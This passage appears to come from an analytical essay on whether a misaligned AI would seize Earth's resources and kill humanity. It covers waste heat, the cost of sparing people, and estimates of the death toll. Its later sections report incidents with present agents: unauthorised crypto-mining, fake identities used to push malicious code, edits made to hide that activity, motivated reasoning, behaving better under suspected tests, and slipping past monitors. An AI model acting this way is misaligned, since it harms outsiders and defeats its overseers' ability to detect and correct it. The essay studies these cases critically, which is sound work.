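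Living things copy themselves much faster. The quickest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes. Freitas (2000) considers hypothetical machines of about 70 million atoms that could copy themselves in 100 seconds by feeding on living matter. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of a single machine could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours.

Freitas then works out what would slow the machines down. The wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from a single starting point, although an AI could release them in many places at once. They might run short of sulphur, which could make copying up to 41 times slower. The tightest limit is heat, because building a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 million joules. To keep global warming to about 4°C, they would have to take 20 months to finish. If the planet were allowed to approach the boiling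 point of water, they could complete their final doubling in about 12 days. At higher temperatures, the heat would begin to boil and then burn the material they feed on.

Freitas concludes that people could detect the heat early and send out their own machines to stop the invading ones. This is reassuring only if people have such defences and no superintelligence is directing the invading machines. The calculation shows that even extremely advanced technology could not work quickly without heating the planet. But nobody has built anything like these machines, and Freitas argues that they would be very unlikely to arise by accident, whereas the waste-heat argument requires only power stations and factories.

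### Leaving for space

A stronger reason for doubt is that an AI might grow mostly in space. Peters's partial swarm would collect about 90 million times as much power as all the sunlight that strikes Earth. Space has no night, no weather and no atmosphere to trap waste heat, although machines there can cool themselves only by radiating heat.

In a study of planet-sized computers, Sandberg explains that a compact computer is easier to supply with energy but harder to cool, and that spreading it out means signals take longer to cross it. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth and more than 16 minutes to cross a swarm the width of the Earth's orbit. This delay would matter to an AI that had to think as a single mind, but the calculating AI could run its calculations separately, so it would lose little by spreading out.

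Starting industry in space would take little energy. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, so launching a million-tonne factory would take about as much energy as humanity uses in an hour. Rockets would waste most of the energy they burned, but even a hundred hours of humanity's energy use is a small amount. If the factory could copy itself using material from asteroids, later doublings could happen far from anyone's farmland.

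However, the AI would begin on Earth, which already has power stations, chip factories and mines. Over billions of years, water and living things have also concentrated Earth's metals into rich ores. An AI might need to double its industry several times here before it could build a factory in space that worked without supplies from Earth. It would then gain by expanding in both places, unless Earth's remaining resources were more trouble than they were worth. How much it would lose by leaving those resources alone is an economic question that the physics of heat doesn't settle.

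### Survivors

Harm on this scale could kill billions of people without killing everyone. In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of how hard it would be for AI to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

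They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and changes to the climate. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles.

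The climate scenario became an extinction threat only when the researchers considered more potent greenhouse gases. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. For any of the scenarios, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls extinction implausible in all three "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

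The report requires intent in the climate scenario because an AI would have to hide such large-scale production from human observers. This seems to contradict the argument from resource seizure, in which nobody seeks extinction, but an AI strong enough to prevail over humanity wouldn't have to hide anything. It would still need to control physical systems and operate without human workers, and the argument assumes that it can do both. The industrial growth would also continue after society had collapsed, because the AI would be building for its own purposes and would not need a reason to kill the survivors.

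The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND studied, and that an AI could take control without killing many people. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to cause extinction. One reader replied that the essay should have named a method RAND had missed. Waste heat from an industry that nobody can stop would be one such method.

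RAND's point about survivors also applies to waste heat. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review, *Extinction of the human species*, likewise finds that extinction would take very improbable or unprecedented events, though it doesn't rule them out. Six degrees of warming, or even 18, would leave parts of Antarctica and the far north cool enough for people, and a few thousand survivors would not need much farmland. They would have thin soil and months of darkness, and the AI might use the same cold places for its data centres. But if its industry stopped growing after nine doublings, some people could survive. Two more doublings would push the planet past the runaway limit, and the poles would eventually become deadly too.

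## What it would cost to spare humanity, and whether an AI would pay

People at the poles would survive only if the AI stopped building on Earth in time. Many people expect it to stop long before the poles were threatened, because it could find nearly everything it wanted beyond Earth. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and there are billions of other galaxies.

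### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky says this objection is common among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would use both.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky puts a price on leaving the Earth alone. Suppose an AI built a Dyson swarm but left a hole so that the Earth still got its usual sunlight. The Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 million metres and is a distance d of about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight that would escape through the hole is

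πR²/(4πd²) = R²/(4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but that doesn't mean he would hand it over. No one could count on getting it by luck either. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in random gifts of $77, it would cover only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

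Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. Yudkowsky's point is that whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on how rich he is. This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system. But if an AI has any reason to spare people, how much it has matters a great deal, because the more it has, the weaker that reason needs to be.

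Besides leaving a hole in the swarm, the AI would have to keep the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth and limit its industry on the ground. But people could live on much less sunlight than the Earth gets now. Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts would be enough to run every human body. If growing their food took a hundred times as much energy in light, people would still need only about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output.

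### The price of a month

For an AI, the biggest drawback of sparing humanity may be delay. To keep the Earth liveable, it would have to move its industry into space before waste heat ruined the climate, which could slow its growth. In the comments on Soares's essay, Christiano guessed that the delay would be more like a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, whose notes on deaths from an AI takeover appeared on the Redwood Research blog, thinks it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

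Delay matters to an AI that wants resources from distant galaxies because the universe is expanding. Even light sent from here today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts this distance at 16.5 billion light years. A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, and the radius shrinks by about one light year every year.

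A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is three times 1/16.5 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion and estimates that it amounts to three galaxies a year. The same method gives the loss from other delays.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 2 trillion | 0.008 |
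| One month | 1 in 66 billion | 0.25 |
| One year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 3 |
| Ten years | 1 in 550 million | 30 |
| One million years | 1 in 5,500 | 3 million |

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people. By Ord's figures, that range corresponds to delays of between two days and five and a half years, so a one-month delay is well within it.

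Ord was writing about human expansion into space, and he saw little reason to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of a successful launch by as much. An AI might therefore delay for its own reasons. The proportions hardly change for slower spacecraft, down to about 2% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard theory that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, and Ord warns that the analysis would need to be redone if that theory turned out to be wrong.

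The month is a guess. If an AI's industry took a year or two to double, moving into space early might delay it by years. But even a century's delay would lose it only about one part in 55 million.

Suppose an AI never left the solar system. The Sun will shine for roughly 5 billion more years, so a month of its light would be about one part in 60 billion of the total remaining, much the same fraction as before. But the Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so if the AI wanted rock, it would give up a great deal by leaving the Earth intact.

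A tiny share of the universe can also contain a huge number of stars. Ord's estimates imply at least 50 billion stars per galaxy, so an AI that waited a month would lose more than 10 billion stars. Soares wrote that burning the living world for energy could speed up an AI's expansion and win it extra galaxies. The living world holds at most about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. If burning it let the AI expand ten days sooner, the AI would gain about 4 billion stars, and an AI that gave human survival no weight would burn it for that gain.

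Greenblatt compares the resources needed for three ways of keeping people alive. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as computer programs, known as uploads, might take only a trillionth. An AI with a very faint wish to keep people alive might therefore settle for uploads. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it, or would agree after thinking it over.

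### How slight a wish would be enough

Suppose the calculating AI valued human survival as much as a billionth of all the runs it could ever complete. Waiting a month would lose it one part in 66 billion of those runs, so it would wait, and it would accept a delay of more than five years if necessary. Because the loss is so small, almost any preference for people to live or die would decide whether the AI spared them.

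The argument from resource seizure works only if Premise 1 is almost exactly true, because an AI that gave human survival even a billionth of the weight it gave everything else would probably spare people.

A reader of the Redwood Research notes objected that an agent can care slightly about something without giving it a small share of its resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might like having people around but always prefer to have another galaxy.

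In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, another reader imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. Killing everyone would lose it 8 billion units, the value of 8 million stars. It would therefore leave a gap in its swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth, since that would take less than a billionth of one star. But Ord's figures imply that it would lose at least 4,700 stars for each second of delay, so it would wait at most about half an hour to avoid killing everyone.

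Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that turned out to be. He agreed that an AI that cared only about how all matter ended up arranged would have no reason to keep people just because they were using some of it first. But he pointed out that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

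An AI could care about people in a way that leads it to spare them, or in a way that doesn't. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount but had only a fixed fondness for people, the value of so many stars would outweigh that fondness. If its behaviour was instead a compromise between many different wishes, it might set aside a small share of resources for each, and a small share would be more than enough for humanity.

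### Where such a wish might come from

Christiano argues that training could accidentally make an AI care a little about the civilisation that created it, because preferences form messily and there are many ways this could happen. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano could see putting the chance that an AI would care at least a little as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

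Another reader of Soares's essay suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. This would make it reluctant to harm people who already existed, though it wouldn't make it want to create people.

People are the only highly intelligent minds we know of, and they care a little about weaker creatures, which is some evidence that such care isn't a fluke. But this evidence comes from a single species, whose evolution and upbringing were nothing like the training of an AI.

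An AI might also spare humanity as part of a bargain. Trading with people directly would protect them only while their work was worth more to the AI than their land, but other powerful beings might offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. For example, an AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens, and living humans would be worth something to any aliens who cared what had happened to the AI's makers.

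An AI might also bargain with beings it would never meet. In acausal trade, two parties who can't communicate each predict what the other would do, and act as if they had made a deal. In Christiano's example, a civilisation that kept control of its AIs could simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that had just defeated humanity couldn't be certain that it wasn't in such a test.

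The AI would lose so little by sparing people that even a tiny chance of being in a test that rewards kindness could justify it. If the reward were worth a thousandth of everything the AI hoped to achieve, waiting a month would be worthwhile even if the chance of being in such a test were only 1 in 66 million.

But arguments that rely on tiny chances of large rewards can support almost any conclusion. A reader of the Redwood Research notes compared this one to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. The wager is weaker if there could be many gods who want different things. Similarly, some aliens might offer more for humans preserved in stasis than for humans who had spent millions of years on a neglected planet.

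The reader who proposed the hypothetical AI that values stars at 1,000 units was also doubtful. This reader argued that aliens would have to be kind in a very specific way, mourning humanity even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else. And if humanity survived in only a few branches of a quantum multiverse, those survivors would have little to offer on behalf of everyone else. Taking all the reasons together, the reader put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at 10 to 15% at most.

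Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens. But he says people who ask why an AI would kill them usually wonder why it wouldn't leave them alone, trade with them or care about them.

### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares also thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals, if that care has to last as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its goals. He and Yudkowsky defend this view in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

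They doubt that an AI would adopt a preference just because it had often read about it. People pick up odd concerns from their surroundings, but this may be a quirk of a species that evolved in tribes and responds to peer pressure.

Even if an AI picked up a slight preference for keeping people, its other preferences could distort that preference. Someone who wants to preserve nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, or larvae that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise alter people to suit its own tastes. In his reply to Christiano, Soares said it was moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans". But he doesn't count replacing people with an improved imitation as sparing humanity.

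Suppose instead that the AI wanted free people to get what they want. The companion lists several ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals.

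These examples make a strong case that slight care wouldn't lead to a good future. They are a weaker argument for extinction, because people are alive in many of them. An AI that held humanity to the morals of the 2020s for ten thousand years would be a tyrant, but premise 5 would be false. Keeping people alive is much easier than giving them a wonderful life, so I expect more kinds of slight care to achieve it.

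That still requires the AI's idea of a living person to match ours closely enough that it wouldn't be satisfied with a recording, a puppet or a heavily edited copy.

### Impatience and neglect

Even if an AI had a slight wish to spare humanity, that might not save anyone. The wish would do little to stop the AI from killing people to win a conflict, or because it had a stronger wish for them to die. Greenblatt also lists conditions under which the wish to spare people wouldn't restrain the AI's industry.

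Ord's estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity assume that the AI cares as much about a galaxy in the distant future as about one today. If it is impatient and discounts the future by a factor of γ per year, a month's delay reduces the present value of everything the AI would gain by a fraction 1 − γ^(1/12).

| Yearly discount factor | Value lost by waiting a month |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 114 |
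| 0.99 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.999999 | 1 in 12 million |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 in 66 billion |

In Thompson's example, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 is patient enough to tax people instead of robbing them. But if its wish to spare humanity were worth a billionth of everything it wanted, that wish would be almost a million times too weak to make it wait a month. Greenblatt points out that an AI this impatient is less likely to take over, because it would care less about gains that came only after a long struggle and would be readier to accept a deal from people.

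An industrial race between AIs is another such condition, and so is neglect, because the AI might never get round to sparing people. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take very little effort, as with the engineers and the anthill. Greenblatt thinks such neglect by an AI is possible but unlikely. A superintelligence planning the industrial use of a whole planet would have plenty of attention to spare, and it would almost certainly notice the eight billion people on it.

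### Estimates of how many would die

Nobody can measure how many people an AI takeover would kill, so every published figure is a judgement. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he explains his reasoning in enough detail for others to see where they disagree.

In 2025, he estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die on average across the possible outcomes. He put the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25%.

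His estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the AI has the motive and it is enough. He then adjusts for a 30% chance that the AI would care a good deal more (more than one part in a thousand), and for the possibility that it wouldn't want to expand quickly at all. His result is a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

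| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The estimates in the last row assume that industry hasn't already killed everyone. The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die from all causes, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity.

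The 15% figure is the closest to the argument from resource seizure, and it depends heavily on Greenblatt's initial 85%. If the chance of a slight motive were only 15%, the most the doubtful reader could accept, the chance that the motive would both exist and be enough would fall from 68% to 12%.

In a 2026 reply, Levin estimates expected deaths at around 89% of humanity if AIs take over. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between, because hospitals, armies and power grids hold back disaster until they fail, and then deaths can rise very suddenly. He compares this to airline accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully weigh people's lives against distant galaxies, because today's AIs often seem irrational when they defy people.

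The airline comparison is weak, because people are spread across a whole planet and RAND's researchers found that killing the last of them would be hard. The 89% figure also seems to assume that no takeover happened in any outcome with few deaths. Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a few people surviving in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If half of humanity dies in the 8% case, expected deaths are 33% of humanity, and dividing this by the 37% chance of the two deadlier outcomes gives 89%. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost no one, the figure would fall to about 70%.

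Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Another participant in the same discussion first estimated a 50% chance that it would kill more than 99% of people, then said "1⁄3 ish" after a little more thought, and suggested 20% in an edit.

MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, are far more pessimistic. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another part of the book's online companion, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They don't claim certainty. They compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend's life.

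Greenblatt and Levin think the exact figure should make little difference to what people do, since a takeover would be terrible even if most people lived through it. Shulman thinks the figure matters for honesty. Most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so warning them of near-certain death would mislead them if it weren't true. He compares such a warning to climate activists' claims that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

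Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He thinks an AI is unlikely to leave humanity confined to the solar system with simple technology. In the other futures he finds plausible, people's bodies are destroyed. He counts that as death, even if an AI or an alien later revives some of those people from a recording.

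## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

Estimates like these depend on what a future AI would care about, which nobody can observe yet, but people can observe what present AI systems do. Developers now let them work as agents for hours or days at a time, and some of these systems have done things nobody asked them to do.

If an AI system acquired resources without being told to, that would support premise 2, that more matter and energy would serve an AI's goals. If it harmed outsiders because that made its task easier, that would support premise 1, because a system that gave those people much weight would look for another way. Either kind of evidence is stronger when the instructions don't suggest the behaviour. For example, if a user asks for every possible way to get rich and a model proposes robbing a bank, that shows little more than that the model can follow instructions.

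### Mining on the company's machines

The Chinese technology company Alibaba reported a case of the first kind. Its technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team there built ROME, an agent that writes and repairs software. ROME learned partly by reinforcement learning, practising tasks inside sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop an agent from affecting anything outside them.

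A firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The team first suspected a break-in or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent, ROME, was running code. The team found from the logs that ROME had, on its own initiative, opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company and used some of the chips set aside for training to mine cryptocurrency.

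No one had prompted the agent to mine, and its tasks didn't require it. The mining took computing power away from training and raised the company's costs. The team calls such behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting an agent use tools while it learns from rewards.

The word "instrumental" goes further than the evidence, because it implies that the mining served some other goal. Cryptocurrency could in principle buy more computing power, but the team doesn't describe ROME spending or saving any, and says the mining didn't help with the tasks. ROME may simply have been imitating people. Its training included a vast amount of code and text, and people often write about criminals who secretly mine on other people's servers. An agent that wanted resources would presumably use the proceeds and mine more as it grew more capable, while an imitator would mine now and then to no purpose.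 The irregular timing fits imitation slightly better, but it isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

The case does show that an agent can divert valuable hardware without being told to and without superhuman abilities. It also shows how easily developers can miss this, since the team learned of the diversion from the firewall rather than from the measurements it was using to follow ROME's training.

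### Someone else's software project

A case of the second kind occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI was running a hacking exercise in which each agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block misuse so that it could measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took action against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

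| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

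AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence. The agent had a hard task and kept looking for ways to complete it, some of which involved deceiving people. AISI had also made mistakes. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it didn't think models needed that instruction after alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. But these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had the information it needed to solve the task as intended and still went after outsiders.

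One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. In Gans's model, a paperclip AI stays weak because it can't trust the helpers it would need. These agents had the same task and could use what others left behind without much risk, so they had less reason to distrust each other.

Mythos 5 needed the maintainer's approval, so the maintainer was part of its plan, unlike the farmers in the story of the calculating AI. By Quinn's test, this was direct agency. The incident is evidence that a model may use outsiders as tools. It is less direct evidence that a model would ruin their surroundings while pursuing something else, though a system willing to deceive a stranger to complete a task seems unlikely to take more care to avoid side effects that harm the stranger, such as the loss of a water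 supply.

### What the model said and what it did

Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed they were, it was mistaken about the facts, and its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

In a study for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In one set of trials, they let the model continue its task, using a simulator without internet access to supply the responses so that the model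 could do no real harm. In another, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every trial, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials.

The prohibition therefore mostly worked, whereas the facts about the maintainer had not. This is useful to anyone who writes instructions for an AI, but the protection is fragile. A disobedience rate of 3 in 25 is high for an explicit order. Forbidding every harmful shortcut in advance is also much harder than forbidding an attack on one maintainer after seeing it planned. The designers of the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model face the same difficulty, since they would have to list everything the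 robot must leave alone.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

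The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When models considered this, they often concluded that the people or the environment were simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer used AI tools, although many human programmers use the same tools. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid justifications of this sort and counted how often they appeared. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had simply been confused, they would sometimes have made bad arguments that the maintainer was real, but the researchers found none.

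They call this motivated reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names it as one of two alignment problems behind this and other recent incidents. The other is a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

One weakness of the replays is that everything in them was simulated, and a model could have correctly suspected this. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. But the original incident doesn't have this weakness, because the maintainer was real and the agent had a working internet connection.

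### Newer models and the problem of knowing they are being tested

Claude Opus 5.5, a more recent Anthropic model, didn't attack in any of the replays. Better training may have reduced the problem. However, Järviniemi and colleagues observed that Opus 5.5 more often noted in its reasoning that its alignment might be being tested, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. They think this may explain part of the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from training and how much from awareness of being tested.

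In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

None of these results shows a model planning anything like Bostrom's treacherous turn. A model can behave better when it suspects a test without having any plan for what it will do afterwards. But testers still face a similar problem, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere if the model can tell the two apart.

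Motivated reasoning can also make misbehaviour harder to detect. Developers use automated monitors to read what their models write and flag anything suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident of its own, which also involved Mythos 5. The company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made it seem justified. An AI could therefore get past such a monitor without lying to its overseers, simply by writing down a bad argument.

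### How much reassurance there is

Present models also provide evidence against the argument, because they can usually explain why a harmful shortcut is wrong. Thorstad takes this moral understanding as a reason to doubt that training would produce catastrophic goals. The replays weaken that reason considerably, since Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the maintainer and attacked anyway. A model's answer to a question is therefore a poor guide to what it will do 50 steps into a difficult task.

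The agents' behaviour is more reassuring. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, they did nothing to outsiders, even though they had internet access and the usual filters were off. Serious incidents also seem rare in other settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. These four cases are weaker evidence of disregard for outsiders than AISI's cases, because the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection.

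Such incidents may be less rare than they look when counted against all the transcripts, because most transcripts gave the model no opportunity to harm anyone outside. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review. A better measure would be how often a model harms outsiders in difficult tasks where it can reach them and gain by harming them. AISI's exercise comes closer to that, and the figure for Mythos 5 there was 9 of 43 runs.

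Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from very low in February 2026 to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this judgement for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

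Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR had much more access for a separate assessment of how far AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in this area.

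METR's judgement is a good reason to expect no catastrophe from the models it covers, but it is reassuring mainly because those models have limited capabilities. The argument from resource seizure is about an AI that could prevail over humanity, and limited capabilities can't restrain such an AI. To count against the argument, evidence would have to show that a model would spare people even if it had the power to do otherwise. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful AIs would try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

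### What carries over to a superintelligence

The two cases support a modest version of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Agents with ordinary tasks can use methods that nobody asked for, and some of those methods harm people who have nothing to do with the task. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't obviously fix this, because Mythos 5 already understood that an attack would harm a real person. Better training might still fix it, and Opus 5.5 may be a sign that it can.

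Mythos 5's behaviour doesn't fit the indifference described in premise 1, though. An indifferent AI, like the calculating AI, could drain the farmers' rivers without first convincing itself that the farmers were simulated. When a model argues that its victims aren't real, this suggests that training has given it some reluctance to harm people, or at least to break rules about harming them. In many other attacks, the models didn't consider harm at all. That looks more like indifference, but a model might overlook harm during a hard task and still care about it when reminded.

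This kind of motivated reasoning is a problem for Greenblatt and Christiano's argument that even a very slight preference could lead an AI to spare humanity. They assume that the AI would compare what it gains with the harm it does. An AI that has decided its victims aren't real won't make that comparison, because it doesn't believe it is doing any harm. A superintelligence that reasoned this way could care a little about people and still kill them, even if sparing them would take almost none of its resources.

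On the other hand, Mythos 5 had much to lose by sparing the maintainer. In the runs with the faulty prompt, the agent believed that leaving outsiders alone meant failing its only task. A superintelligence that left the Earth alone would give up perhaps a billionth of what it could otherwise obtain. People who would lie to keep their jobs might not lie to save a penny, and an AI might likewise make excuses less often as the temptation shrank. The runs in which the agent could have solved the task properly count against this hope, but only a little, because the proper solution was still difficult.

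Neither case provides much evidence about premise 2. Mythos 5 acquired accounts and tried to gain access to other people's machines because it was looking for one piece of data, and there is no sign that it would have kept collecting accounts after finding it. ROME diverted chips that were already in the building. Neither agent built up a stock of resources for later use, as the theorems about power suggest a patient agent would. An agent would show an open-ended appetite for resources if it finished its task and then kept acquiring whatever computing power or money was within reach, to check its work or guard against interference, as Bostrom's paperclip AI does. Testers could try this experiment with present models, but they would have to make it realistic enough that the models didn't recognise it as a test, which is already proving difficult.
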